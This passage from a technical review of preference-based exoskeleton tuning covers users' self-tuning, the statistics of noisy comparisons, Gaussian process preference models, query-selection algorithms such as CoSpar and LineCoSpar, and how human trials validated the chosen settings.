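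Participants all started from the same timings and adjusted them with a thumbstick while walking on a treadmill. A monitor displayed the torque profile, and each change took effect when the participant clicked the stick. The researchers asked people to find the setting they preferred "that reduces walking effort", so the study did not test preference alone. They set no time limit and told participants to explore the full range of each timing and to take at least five to ten steps between changes.

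People took 10.9 minutes on average to find a setting they were happy with, and the slowest took 16.2 minutes. A technical fault erased one person's search, but the other ten tried a median of 30.5 settings and spent an average of 18.7 seconds on each. One participant tried 111 settings at about six seconds each, while nobody else tried more than 36. The participants' final choices varied widely, with timings differing by up to 22.5% of a stride.

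Schäfer and colleagues estimate that the 16.6% energy saving over zero torque is equivalent to a 13.1% saving over walking without the device, after accounting for its weight. That is a good result for a search that needed no breathing measurements, but it is unclear how much of it came from the tuning. The team did not measure energy use at the starting setting, and the average final timings were all within six percentage points of their starting values. Shifting single timings afterwards by up to 8% of a stride also made little difference. For 14 of the 16 shifts, the team could show that any average change in the saving was smaller than five percentage points. The starting setting may therefore have saved many participants almost as much energy as the tuned one.

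The participants also did not compare their final setting with another in a blind test. We know they were satisfied enough to stop, but not whether they would have chosen that setting over the other one.

Participants reported a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own movements, with the assistance they had chosen than at zero torque. The researchers measured this by asking how far they agreed with four statements, such as that the exoskeleton moved as they wanted it to. The average score was 0.80 out of 1 at zero torque and 0.49 with the chosen assistance, and it fell for ten of the 11 people. Choosing when a motor pushes your leg evidently doesn't make the push feel like your own, at least at first. The researchers tested no other assisted setting, so we can't tell whether people feel more or less in control with self-tuned assistance than with assistance chosen by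 an algorithm.

### What a one-at-a-time search can miss

Participants could change several timings before applying them, but 97.5% of the time they changed only one. This is a natural way to search because it shows which change caused the new feeling, but it can fail when two timings need to change together.

Suppose a wearer would like the backward torque to peak earlier and the forward torque to begin earlier. Moving only one distorts the profile and feels worse. The scores in the table are made up, and a higher score means the wearer likes the setting more.

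| | Forward torque begins as before | Begins 4% earlier | Begins 8% earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backward torque peaks as before** | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| **Peaks 4% earlier** | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| **Peaks 8% earlier** | 1 | 7 | 10 |

Someone who starts in the top left corner and changes one timing at a time will find that every change lowers the score. They will stop at 6 and believe they have found their favourite, although moving both timings by 4% would have raised the score to 8, and moving both by 8% would have raised it to 10.

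We don't know how often this happened to Schäfer's participants. On average, they moved both of these timings about 5% or 6% earlier, so at least some of them shifted the two together by adjusting them in turn. But a typical person explored only 11% to 16% of a stride for each timing, about half the range the group covered, and some people moved a timing in only one direction from its starting value. Their adjustments did not get smaller as the search went on, which would have been a sign that they were closing in on a favourite.

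One remedy is to add a control that moves the whole profile earlier or later. Another is to let an algorithm propose combinations that the wearer would be unlikely to try. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that users could quickly find a promising region themselves, and an algorithm could then make finer adjustments. This division of labour seems good, but the algorithm should also test a few settings outside that region in case the wearer stopped searching too early.

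### How many answers does it take to overcome noise?

If a wearer is unsure about a pair of settings, a researcher can ask about it several times and go with the majority. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, meaning that it matches the preference the wearer would express most often, and that the answers are independent. For an odd number of answers n, the probability that the majority is right is:

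P(majority right) = Σₖ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of right answers, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n answers are right. With p = 0.75 and n = 9, at least five answers have to be right, and the sum is 0.951.

The number of repeats rises steeply as the answers get closer to random. The times in the table assume 50 seconds per comparison, roughly the pace in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, where 20 comparisons and a short final test took 20.6 minutes on average.

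| Chance that each answer is right | Answers needed for a 95% reliable majority | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 3 | 2.5 minutes |
| 75% | 9 | 7.5 minutes |
| 61% | About 55 | About 46 minutes |

The 61% case is that of the average wearer judging a typical energy saving.

Comparing settings that are further apart usually works better. On the curve that Medrano and colleagues fitted to judgements of effort, doubling the gap from one just-noticeable difference to two raises the share of correct answers from 75% to 89%, which reduces the number of answers needed from nine to three. The exact figures may not hold for preferences, but a larger gap should still help whenever it makes the better setting more obvious.

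Repeating a question only removes errors that vary from one answer to the next. If a wearer tends to favour the second setting they try, asking nine times in the same order may produce the same wrong answer nine times. Swapping the order on half the trials reduces this problem. An algorithm that shares information between similar settings can also learn from nine different pairs instead of one pair repeated nine times.

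### Skipping pairs that feel the same

Arens and colleagues measured what people could feel before trying to learn what they preferred. They studied an exosuit that supports the back during lifting, a task that takes enough physical and mental effort to make every query demanding. The exosuit's two parameters set the strength of assistance during lifting and during lowering.

The researchers first measured the just-noticeable difference for each parameter. Participants tried two settings that differed in only one parameter and said which gave more assistance. The researchers used these thresholds to keep the preference algorithm from choosing pairs that would feel the same.

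Each block of the preference experiment had just 12 forced choices. Rodemann and colleagues describe what appear to be the same data, from 15 healthy people who each completed three blocks while lifting a two-kilogram load. Each person's preferences were consistent, but they differed between people, partly depending on body dimensions. Participants generally wanted more help with lifting than with lowering.

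These results are encouraging for so few questions, but their consistency does not show how much the thresholds helped. With only two parameters to tune, 12 choices might have been enough without them. Measuring thresholds also takes time. A researcher could skip this step for new wearers by using one group's average threshold, but some people are much more sensitive than others, and a threshold that is too high for a sensitive wearer would prevent the algorithm from making adjustments that they could feel.

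Comparing only settings that the user can tell apart could save many questions. The ankle exoskeleton used by Baek and colleagues had 775 settings, because its torque could peak at 31 different times, from 45% to 60% of the gait cycle, and at 25 different strengths, from 8 to 20 newton-metres. Suppose a wearer could notice only changes of at least 4 percentage points in timing or 3 newton-metres in strength. Four timings and five strengths would then cover the range, leaving 20 settings. If every answer were correct, it could take ten comparisons to pick out one of 775 settings, but only five to pick out one of 20.

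Someone may feel a difference and still not care about it, so thresholds do not prevent every uninformative question. But they can indicate when to stop asking. Once the remaining candidates all feel the same to the wearer, the algorithm can pick any of them without a noticeable loss.

### Spacing, trial length and rest

The two options in an early comparison should therefore differ by well over the threshold, perhaps around twice as much, and later pairs can be closer. Some pairs will still be hard to judge. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, participants were less likely to choose the algorithm's final setting over a random alternative when the two were similar. When users adjust a setting themselves, the steps should also be large enough to feel. Eight of Schäfer's participants made changes of only 0.5% of a stride, which they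 probably could not feel.

How long each trial should last depends on what the wearer is judging. A few steps may be enough to notice a badly timed push, but not a strap that starts to rub after ten minutes. Schäfer and colleagues suggest about 5 to 20 seconds per setting when people tune a device themselves, and Baek and colleagues let participants answer as soon as they felt ready. If every trial were long, the wearer would find it harder to remember the previous setting and have time for fewer queries. It makes more sense to narrow the options with short trials and then have the wearer take a longer walk with the last two or three.

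Wearers should try the two settings in a comparison one right after the other, and be able to return to the first, so that they have less to remember. According to Schäfer and colleagues, participants in *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* could try both settings as often as they needed. They spent about 50% longer on each setting than Schäfer's participants did, but the extra time is reasonable if it prevents guesses.

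Earlier trials can also influence later answers. Baek and colleagues suspect that some people became wary of strong ankle assistance after feeling it at the wrong point in the step. The first nine settings at each walking speed included the strongest torque at both the earliest and latest timings, so this could easily have happened near the start. A gentler approach would begin with moderate settings and try strong assistance again once the timing was better.

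Rest matters because a tired person may want different assistance from a rested one. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* gave participants a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and kept the day's experiments under two hours. Dal Prete and colleagues allowed at least three minutes between activities. Breaks should come between comparisons, because a wearer who rests partway through one may prefer whichever setting comes after the break. At 50 seconds per comparison, 15 minutes of walking allows about 18 comparisons. Someone who can walk for only five minutes at a time will complete about six before resting.

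## Turning comparisons into a model and choosing the next one

A few dozen comparisons cannot cover hundreds of settings, so algorithms use a statistical model to estimate the utility of every setting, including untried ones. They then use the estimates to choose the next comparison.

### The standard model

*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) used a model that Chu and Ghahramani introduced in 2005, and much of the later exoskeleton work has kept the model's main parts. The device was Atalante, an exoskeleton that does the walking for people whose legs are paralysed. Each setting was a complete walking pattern with, for example, a particular step length.

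The model starts from a Gaussian process, which describes the utilities before the wearer has answered anything. Every setting has an expected utility of zero and the same uncertainty. A formula called a kernel then gives the covariance between the utilities of two settings, x and x′:

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−½ · Σₕ ((xₕ − x′ₕ) / ℓₕ)²)

Here xₕ is the value of parameter h, and s² is the variance of each utility. The length scale ℓₕ determines how quickly the correlation between the utilities of two settings falls as that parameter changes. The correlation is 0.61 for settings one length scale apart and 0.01 for settings three length scales apart. If the length scale for the timing of an ankle push were 4% of the gait cycle, the utilities of pushes at 52% and 56% would be closely related, while those of pushes at 40% and 52% would be almost uncorrelated.

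The second part of the model connects utilities to answers. The wearer's impression of a setting is its utility plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and the wearer picks the setting that made the better impression. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2 σ, so:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ))

f(A) and f(B) are the utilities, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Equal utilities give a 50% chance of either answer. If A's utility is higher by √2 σ, the wearer chooses A 84% of the time. Adding the same amount to every utility changes none of these probabilities, which is why comparisons alone cannot show whether the best setting is any good.

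Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, replaced Φ with a logistic curve, in which c sets the amount of noise:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f(A) − f(B)) / c))

If c is chosen to match σ, the two curves are nearly the same over the middle of their range, but the logistic curve gives surprising answers a higher probability. When the difference is so large that the chance of a wrong answer is about 1 in 30,000 under the normal curve, it is about 1 in 900 under a matching logistic curve. A slip of the tongue therefore distorts the estimates less with the logistic curve. The team adopted it because it worked better in their tests, not because of evidence about how people make mistakes.

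Neither formula has a place for "no preference". Baek and colleagues added one with a band of indifference. If Δ is f(A) − f(B), ε is half the width of the band and σₚ is the noise in the difference, then:

P(A preferred) = Φ((Δ − ε) / σₚ)

P(no preference) = Φ((ε − Δ) / σₚ) − Φ((−ε − Δ) / σₚ)

P(B preferred) = Φ((−Δ − ε) / σₚ)

They set ε to 0.15 and σₚ to 0.20, on a scale where each utility has a standard deviation of 1. With these values, the wearer reports a tie 55% of the time when two settings are equally good. If A is better by 0.3, the wearer picks A 77% of the time, reports a tie 21% of the time and picks B about 1% of the time, so a tie is evidence that the two utilities are close.

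The logistic version by Tucker and colleagues discards ties and so loses the evidence in them. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* keeps some of that evidence by recording a tie as two opposite preferences, one for each setting. Their combined probability is highest when the two utilities are equal, so they pull the two estimates together. They leave the average estimate unchanged only if the two estimates were already equal, a condition the paper omits.

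After each answer, the algorithm uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of utilities that fit the answer and lower the probability of the others. The result is no longer exactly Gaussian, because an answer for A removes much of the probability from utilities that rank A lower. Most of these methods therefore use the Laplace approximation. The algorithm finds the most probable set of utilities, measures how sharply the probability falls around it, and substitutes a Gaussian with the same peak and curvature.

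The model could instead predict the outcome of every possible pair directly. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that this doubles the number of dimensions, so six parameters would become twelve. Giving each setting its own utility avoids the doubling but rules out circular preferences. If a wearer really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the model has to treat one of those answers as a mistake.

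### One update by hand

Suppose a wearer compares an ankle push at 52% of the gait cycle (A) with one at 40% (B). With the 4% length scale, the two utilities are almost independent. Each has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and σ = 1.

Before the wearer answers, the difference in utility has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The difference in the wearer's impressions also includes two errors, each with a variance of 1, so its variance is 4 and its standard deviation is 2. The wearer prefers A, so the difference in impressions was positive. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 averages 2 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.60 when it is positive. Half of the variance in impressions comes from real differences in utility and half from error, so the expected difference in utility is half of 1.60, or 0.80.

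The chance that the wearer would give the same answer again also rises. The impressions from two separate comparisons of A and B have a correlation of 0.5, because they depend on the same utilities but have different errors. The probability that both favour A is therefore 1/4 + arcsin(0.5)/(2π) = 1/3. Dividing this by 1/2, the probability that the first favours A, gives a 2/3 chance that the second favours A if the first did.

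Nobody has tried a third push, C, at 56%. It is one length scale from A, so its correlation with A is about 0.6, and it has almost no correlation with B. A's expected utility has risen by 0.40, so C's rises by 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24. The table also includes a setting D that is uncorrelated with the others.

| Setting | Expected utility after one answer | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
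| A, which the wearer preferred | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| C, similar to A | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| D, unrelated | 0 | 1.00 |
| B, which the wearer rejected | −0.40 | 0.92 |

The uncertainty has barely changed, so one answer is weak evidence about any single setting, but it is evidence about all the nearby settings too. The model now gives C a 63% chance of being preferred to B, although the wearer has not yet walked with C. If the wearer then compares C with B and prefers C, A's expected utility rises again, from 0.40 to 0.51, even though A was not in that comparison. Several different comparisons can thus add support for the same cluster of similar settings, so smoothness reduces the number of queries needed.

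The 0.80 comes from an exact calculation. The Laplace approximation would give 0.72, because the most probable difference is smaller than the average one. That error is small compared with the remaining uncertainty.

A worse problem is that someone has to choose the length scales and the noise level. If a length scale is too long, the model smooths over a narrow peak and may never find it. If it is too short, the model treats similar settings as unrelated, and the wearer has to try far more of them. Tucker and colleagues tuned step length between 8 and 18 centimetres, using a length scale of 3 centimetres. Their noise level implied that a person comparing two unrelated settings would choose the better one about 91% of the time, compared with 75% in the worked example. If wearers were less reliable than their noise level implied, the model's uncertainty would have shrunk too quickly.

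An algorithm can estimate these values from the answers as they come in, but a few answers provide little information about them, and the extra computation takes time. Baek and colleagues used the same values for everyone.

### A simpler model with named features

Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, assumed that utility is a weighted sum of features of the torque profile:

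f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

The hip exoskeleton pulled the thigh backwards and then forwards. The six features were the size, peak time and rise time of the torque in each direction. The algorithm adjusted only six weights over 12 comparisons. It represented its uncertainty by sampling many sets of weights that fitted the answers reasonably well. It used a logistic curve to model the person's choice between two options.

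The weights are easy to interpret. For example, a negative weight on peak time means that the wearer prefers the torque to peak earlier. But a weighted sum cannot represent a preference for a middle value. If earlier is better, the earliest possible time is best, so the model's ideal setting has every parameter at its minimum or maximum. Ramella and colleagues chose from 40 randomly generated profiles, so the best available one might be less extreme.

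For all eight participants, the backward torque ended up peaking close to the earliest time allowed. They may have wanted it there, but the linear model would also push the peak towards that limit for someone who preferred it slightly later. Ramella and colleagues acknowledge the linear assumption as a limitation.

Adding the square of each feature would let the model represent a favourite in the middle of a range, and adding products would let it represent parameters that need to change together. With six parameters, the model would then have 27 weights instead of six, and the researcher would still have to guess the right shape in advance. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) proposed using a Gaussian process to avoid that guess while still choosing queries actively. The linear model remains attractive when the ranges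 are narrow and there are only about a dozen answers, because it may then be accurate enough and there is much less to estimate.

### Trying a plausible favourite

Tucker and colleagues' algorithm, CoSpar, builds on the standard model and chooses settings by Thompson sampling. It draws a utility function at random from the model, with more plausible functions more likely to be drawn, and selects the setting where that function is highest. If A and B were the only options in the worked example, it would choose A 75% of the time after one answer for A, 88% after two and 94% after three. It keeps trying B while there is a fair chance that B is better, but less often as evidence for A grows.

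CoSpar can draw several settings per round for the wearer to compare with one another, or draw one at a time for the wearer to compare with trials they remember. It can also use the wearer's own suggestions, called coactive feedback.

The team tested these options on 100 made-up utility functions, each covering a grid of 900 settings, with 150 simulated trials. Drawing fresh pairs was the slowest way to learn, because 150 trials produced only 75 comparisons, while comparing each trial with the previous one produced 149. Suggestions helped in every version, although the simulated user always suggested a move towards higher utility, which real wearers may not manage.

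CoSpar's calculations become impractical with many parameters. If each of d parameters has m possible values, there are mᵈ settings, and the algorithm updates its model for all of them after every answer. Six parameters with ten values each make a million settings, and the algorithm would have to invert a matrix of the covariances between them, which has a trillion entries. Tucker and colleagues found the wait between trials inconvenient with four parameters and the calculation unworkable with five or more.

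Tucker and colleagues solved this in 2020 with LineCoSpar, which considers one line through the space of settings at a time:

1. Find the setting with the highest expected utility so far.
2. Draw a line through it in a random direction and mark evenly spaced settings along the line.
3. Update the model only for these settings and those the wearer has already tried or suggested.
4. Draw a utility function by Thompson sampling, and have the wearer walk with its best setting.
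5. Ask the wearer to compare this trial with the previous one and suggest a change, then start again.

With ten settings on each line, the thirtieth trial involves at most 68 settings instead of a million. This count grows slowly with each trial but does not depend on the number of parameters. Moving along most random lines also changes several parameters together, so the search can find improvements that a person adjusting one control at a time would miss.

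This makes the computation manageable, but the wearer still has to provide the information. A single line covers very little of a six-dimensional space, and the search relies on each new line containing a slightly better setting than the last. The search should work best when only a few parameters matter or when preferences for them are linked, as they would be if people who like short steps also like quick ones.

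The simulations support the method but don't show how much of the improvement came from the lines. LineCoSpar beat CoSpar on a standard test function with three parameters, but it also used the logistic answer model. On random functions of six parameters, it reached high values in about 20 trials with suggestions. However, the formula printed for those functions is linear in every parameter, which makes them far easier to learn than a function with a peak in the middle. LineCoSpar also worked with moderate noise on a harder six-parameter test with several peaks. Baek and colleagues still used the line method for their simulations in 2026.

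*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* takes a different approach to the same problem. It gives each candidate setting a score:

Score(x) = m(x) + √β · c(x)

m(x) is the expected utility, c(x) is the uncertainty, and a larger β favours settings the model knows less about. With β at 2.5, the starting value listed in the paper, the scores in the worked example would be 1.85 for A, 1.77 for C, 1.58 for D and 1.05 for B. The algorithm picks two settings for each comparison, using a larger β for one so that it is more adventurous than the other. β is supposed to shrink as the model improves, but it falls by only 1% per comparison, so after 20 comparisons the weight on uncertainty is still about 90% of what it was.

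The algorithm scores a limited number of candidate settings instead of every possible one. Nine tenths of them come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the settings with the highest estimated utility, and the rest can come from anywhere. This narrows the search much faster than random lines would, but misleading early answers may narrow it to the wrong region.

### Asking for information

An algorithm can also choose the comparison it expects to learn the most from. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that how "the most" is defined matters a great deal. A popular method, volume removal, looks for the question whose answer is expected to rule out the most possible preferences. The paper proves that the ideal question under this criterion, taken literally, offers the user two identical options. The question scores well because the algorithm cannot predict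 the answer, but the user can only choose at random, so the answer reveals nothing about their preferences.

Information gain corrects this by subtracting the user's own uncertainty:

Information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | f)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the algorithm knew the person's utilities, averaged over the utilities that are still plausible.

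Before the first answer in the worked example, comparing A and B has an information gain of 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. For two settings with a correlation of 0.9, the gain is about 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 bits. Both answers are equally likely under the model in each case, but a question about the similar pair yields only about a seventh as much information. Choosing questions by information gain therefore favours pairs that the wearer can tell apart, without a separate rule about just-noticeable differences. This works well only if the model's noise level is realistic.

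Ideally, the algorithm would plan the whole session in advance, including how each answer should change later questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) notes that this problem is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. In practice, algorithms choose the best next question and repeat the calculation after each answer.

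Bıyık and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop asking questions. Each question has a threshold that reflects the effort of answering it, and the algorithm stops when no question's information gain exceeds its threshold. The rule is sensible, but someone has to decide how many bits justify another minute of walking. The threshold would be easier to set if a question's value were measured by how much it should improve the final setting.

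General information gain also rewards learning about settings that the wearer will never use. Thatte, Duan and Geyer (2017), in *A Sample-Efficient Black-Box Optimizer*, avoided this by using predictive entropy search with preferences, which counts only information about where the best setting lies. The algorithm draws 12 plausible utility functions and finds the best setting under each. It then looks for a comparison whose answer is hard to predict now but would be fairly predictable if any one of those 12 settings were known to be the best. After the wearer answers, a setting becomes less likely to be the best if assuming it was best led to the wrong prediction. Choosing a question took about five seconds.

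In simulations with two to four parameters, the method found better settings than random comparisons did, although the advantage took longer to appear as parameters were added. With five parameters and 100 questions, the difference was not significant. Thatte and colleagues suspect that 12 samples were too few to represent where the best setting could be in a larger space.

They also ran a pilot study in which seven people without amputations wore a powered knee prosthesis attached to a modified brace. Three algorithms each tuned three parameters over 50 comparisons, with ten seconds of walking per setting. The participants then rated each of the three final settings six times, from 1 to 5.

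| Method | Median rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy search | 4 | 4.0 |
| Random, evenly spread comparisons | 4 | 3.5 |
| Expected improvement | 3 | 3.1 |

Expected improvement, the rule Ding and colleagues used with breathing measurements, did worse here, probably because it treats each query as a measurement of utility and ignores how noisy comparisons are. It often selected neighbouring settings to compare, which are the hardest to tell apart. Its recommendation also stopped changing sooner than those of the other methods, so a stable recommendation is not necessarily a good one.

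Random comparisons did surprisingly well. With only three parameters and 50 answers, the model could apparently learn a good deal from almost any reasonable spread of questions. Choosing questions carefully should matter more when fewer can be asked, but the choice then has to rely on a model fitted to very few answers.

### The best setting or the whole landscape

Thompson sampling and predictive entropy search concentrate on finding a person's favourite setting. After 150 simulated trials, CoSpar had learned a sharp peak in utility around the best setting but much less about the utilities of the other settings. Concentrating on the favourite is usually the right use of time for someone who just wants a comfortable device.

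A map of the wearer's preferences across all settings is useful when their favourite might not be available. A clinician who wants to rule out settings that harm a patient's gait needs to know which of the remaining settings the patient likes. The map also shows how precisely the device must be controlled, because small errors hardly matter near a broad peak in preference but matter more near a narrow one. Researchers can compare maps to see which parameters different people care about. However, mapping all the settings makes the wearer spend more time on mediocre ones and gives less detail around the best one.

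*ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm designed to learn the landscape without repeatedly exposing people to walking patterns they hate. After each trial, the user labels the pattern "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good" and can also compare it with the previous one. "Very bad" means the pattern felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that the user never wants to repeat it.

The model places three thresholds on the utility scale to separate the four labels. If b₁ is the lowest threshold, the algorithm considers a setting only if:

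estimated utility + λ × uncertainty > b₁

The algorithm is more willing to try uncertain settings when λ is positive and needs better evidence before trying them when λ is negative. Among the settings that pass, it chooses the one whose label and comparison should provide the most information. In simulations with a λ of −0.45, the algorithm ran fewer very bad trials and predicted preferences among the remaining settings about as well as a search with no restrictions. It still has to try some bad settings to learn where they are, so it can't guarantee safety. The approach is suitable when a bad setting would only cause discomfort, but a setting that could injure someone should be excluded from the start.

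Li and colleagues tested ROIAL with the Atalante exoskeleton on three people without disabilities. Four parameters (step length, step duration, and the sideways and forward tilt of the pelvis) gave 1,750 possible walking patterns. To keep the calculation fast, the algorithm considered a random 500 of them for each query. Each person tried 30 patterns, less than 2% of the total, and then ten more to test the model's predictions.

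All three landscapes had low utilities where both tilts were smallest, but the best step lengths and durations differed between them. Step duration and sideways tilt most influenced the estimated utilities of the two experienced users, while forward tilt most influenced the newcomer's. With only three people, this is weak evidence that experience changes what someone pays attention to.

Most predicted labels were within one category of the user's answer. That is a weak test with four categories, since a model that always predicted "neutral" would be within one category of every answer except "very bad". The labels were also noisy, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that the method can produce a plausible map in 30 trials, but not that its details are right.

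### How much can thirty trials reveal?

If any of the million settings that six parameters can produce could be the favourite, singling it out takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. A comparison provides at most one bit, and mistakes reduce this. If an answer is right with probability p, it provides at most:

1 + p · log₂(p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

| Chance that each answer is right | Bits per comparison | Fewest comparisons for 20 bits |
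|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20 |
| 89% | 0.50 | 40 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 106 |
| 61% | 0.035 | About 570 |

The answer in the worked example was also right 75% of the time on average, but it provided 0.28 bits. The extra information was about how large the difference between the settings was, not which setting was better.

Thirty trials, each compared with the one before, give 29 comparisons. At 75% accuracy, these provide about 5.5 bits, enough to distinguish around 44 possibilities. Split evenly over six parameters, that is less than one bit each, too little to identify the correct half of each parameter's range. No rule for choosing queries can exceed this limit, so an algorithm that succeeds in 30 trials must use other information or solve an easier problem.

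Fewer comparisons are needed if preferences vary smoothly across settings. In their simulations, Baek and colleagues used a length scale of 30% of each parameter's range. If settings within one length scale count as roughly the same, each parameter has about 3.3 distinct values, and six parameters have about 1,400 combinations. Identifying the preferred combination takes 10.4 bits, or 56 comparisons at 75% accuracy. If the wearer cares about only three of the parameters, it takes 5.2 bits, or 28 comparisons. These rough figures assume nearly ideal questions, but they show how much the number of comparisons depends on the assumptions about preferences.

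Prior knowledge can narrow the search before the first question. LineCoSpar searched maximum step heights only between 6.5 and 7.5 centimetres, a range from which the engineers had already excluded nearly everything a wearer might have disliked. Data from other people can narrow the search further if their preferences are similar enough.

Richer answers can also provide more information. A label with four categories can provide up to two bits. A suggestion that names one of six parameters, a direction and a large or small change has 24 possible forms, so it could provide up to 4.6 bits. Real labels and suggestions provide less because they contain mistakes.

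Accepting a good setting instead of searching for the favourite also reduces the number of comparisons needed. Finding one in the best tenth takes only 3.3 bits, or about 18 comparisons at 75% accuracy. A typical setting from that tenth is better than 95% of all the settings, so it would usually win a comparison with a random alternative, even if it were quite different from the wearer's favourite.

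## What human trials achieved and how the results were checked

Twenty or thirty queries should therefore be enough to find a setting that the wearer likes, though not necessarily their exact favourite. The four trials in the table tested this on people, using only each wearer's own data. After learning, each team ran validation comparisons, in which the wearer compared the chosen setting with at least one alternative. CoSpar and LineCoSpar are algorithms by Tucker and colleagues, and PbBO comes from *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*.

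| Trial | People | What they tuned | Queries | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSpar | 3 | Step length | 20 trials | Blind ranking of three gaits | All three people agreed with the model |
| LineCoSpar | 6 | Six gait parameters | 30 trials | Four comparisons each with random gaits | Chosen gait won 20 of 24 |
| Ramella and colleagues | 8 | Six features of hip torque | 12 comparisons | Chosen profile against altered versions | Most choices held, but four people's did not when rise times changed |
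| PbBO | 5 | Six parameters of hip torque | 20 comparisons per run | Comparisons with random profiles | Chosen profile won 90.7% |

### From one parameter to six

The three CoSpar participants had no disabilities and walked in the Atalante exoskeleton, with 15 possible step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each trial they gave a comparison and could also make a suggestion. After five trials, the model had narrowed its search to a fairly small range. After 20, each person walked with the gaits that the model rated best, average and worst, in random order, and ranked them without knowing its predictions. All three rankings matched the model's. A random ranking would match one time in six, so all three would match by chance only one time in 216. The model had clearly learned something, but telling the best gait from the worst is a very easy test. One participant then tuned step length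 together with step duration, and later with step width, and the blind rankings again agreed with the model.

LineCoSpar was tested on a harder problem, with six participants who had never used an exoskeleton tuning six parameters in about an hour of testing. Tucker and colleagues then ran six more trials without telling them that the learning phase was over. Four people preferred the chosen gait to a random one every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one preferred it only once.

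The chosen step lengths ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 centimetres, almost the full range available. This spread may reflect strong individual tastes, but a search based on a few noisy answers could also lead people with identical tastes to different settings. Running the search twice on each person would help separate the two explanations. If tastes differ, one person's two results should be closer together than the results of two different people.

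Ramella and colleagues used the fewest queries. Their participants first spent ten minutes getting used to a standard profile. In a later session, they made 12 comparisons, walking for 20 seconds with each profile and five seconds without assistance in between. After a rest, they compared their chosen profile with versions in which the team had changed the peak torques, peak times or rise times. Most participants stuck with their choice, but four did not when the rise times changed. The paper's abstract describes the choices as consistent, which overstates the consistency for rise time.

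Some indirect evidence also suggests that these people's answers were meaningful. The researchers calculated how much of the exoskeleton's power worked against the leg's movement. People tended to choose profiles that wasted less power this way, although the learning algorithm did not use that calculation.

### PbBO and its sampling method

The PbBO participants were aged 23 to 27 and already knew the exoskeleton. They tuned the time and size of the torque at three points in the gait cycle, in two separate runs at each of three walking speeds. The paper's text mentions two validation comparisons per run, but its diagram shows five. Five fits the results better, because 90.7% would then be 136 wins out of 150, and the best participant's 96.7% would be 29 out of 30.

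To decide where to look for new candidates, PbBO gives every setting i that the wearer has tried a weight:

wᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the estimated utility of setting i, and the sum covers all settings tried so far. Most new candidates come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the weighted average of those settings, with its width set by their weighted spread.

Suppose a wearer has tried peak times of 50%, 60% and 70% of the gait cycle, with estimated utilities of 1, 0 and −1. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so new candidates centre on 54%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. If all three utilities were equal, the centre would be 60% and the standard deviation 8.2 points.

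The team also ran searches without this sampling method, but these searches had not settled after 20 comparisons. In two people, the profiles from these searches led to 5.8% and 20.5% more peak muscle activity, at slow and medium walking speeds, than PbBO's profiles did.

This is weak evidence for the method, because a search that keeps narrowing will settle whether or not it has found the right region. The weights increase the risk of settling in the wrong one, since each tried setting has its own weight and an area gains influence just by being visited often. Asking people to compare the profiles from the two methods directly would have been a better test.

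The team also measured energy use in two or three participants. With the tuned profiles, they used 14.5% to 15.4% less energy than with the exoskeleton switched off, and 8.6% to 13.0% less than without the exoskeleton. On an 800-metre outdoor route, the saving over walking without it was 4.5%. A standard profile might have saved just as much energy, but the team did not test one.

### Four out of four

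Someone with no preference has a 1 in 16 chance of choosing the algorithm's setting all four times. In a group of six such people, there is a 32% chance that at least one will do so. A single perfect score in the LineCoSpar trial is therefore weak evidence that the method worked for that person.

The group result is much stronger. If all six people had been guessing, the chosen gait would have had only about a 1 in 1,300 chance of winning at least 20 of the 24 comparisons. The result for the person who chose it only once is harder to interpret. Even if the method worked equally well for everyone, with the chosen gait winning 83% of the time, there would be about a 9% chance of at least one of six people scoring that low. The method probably did work less well for this person, but the low score could have been bad luck.

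These calculations assume independent answers, but each person walked with the chosen gait in only two of the six trials and with random gaits in the other four. A stumble on one walk with the chosen gait could have affected two comparisons.

More comparisons make it easier to tell a real preference from luck. The table shows how often a setting would pass four possible tests, again assuming independent answers.

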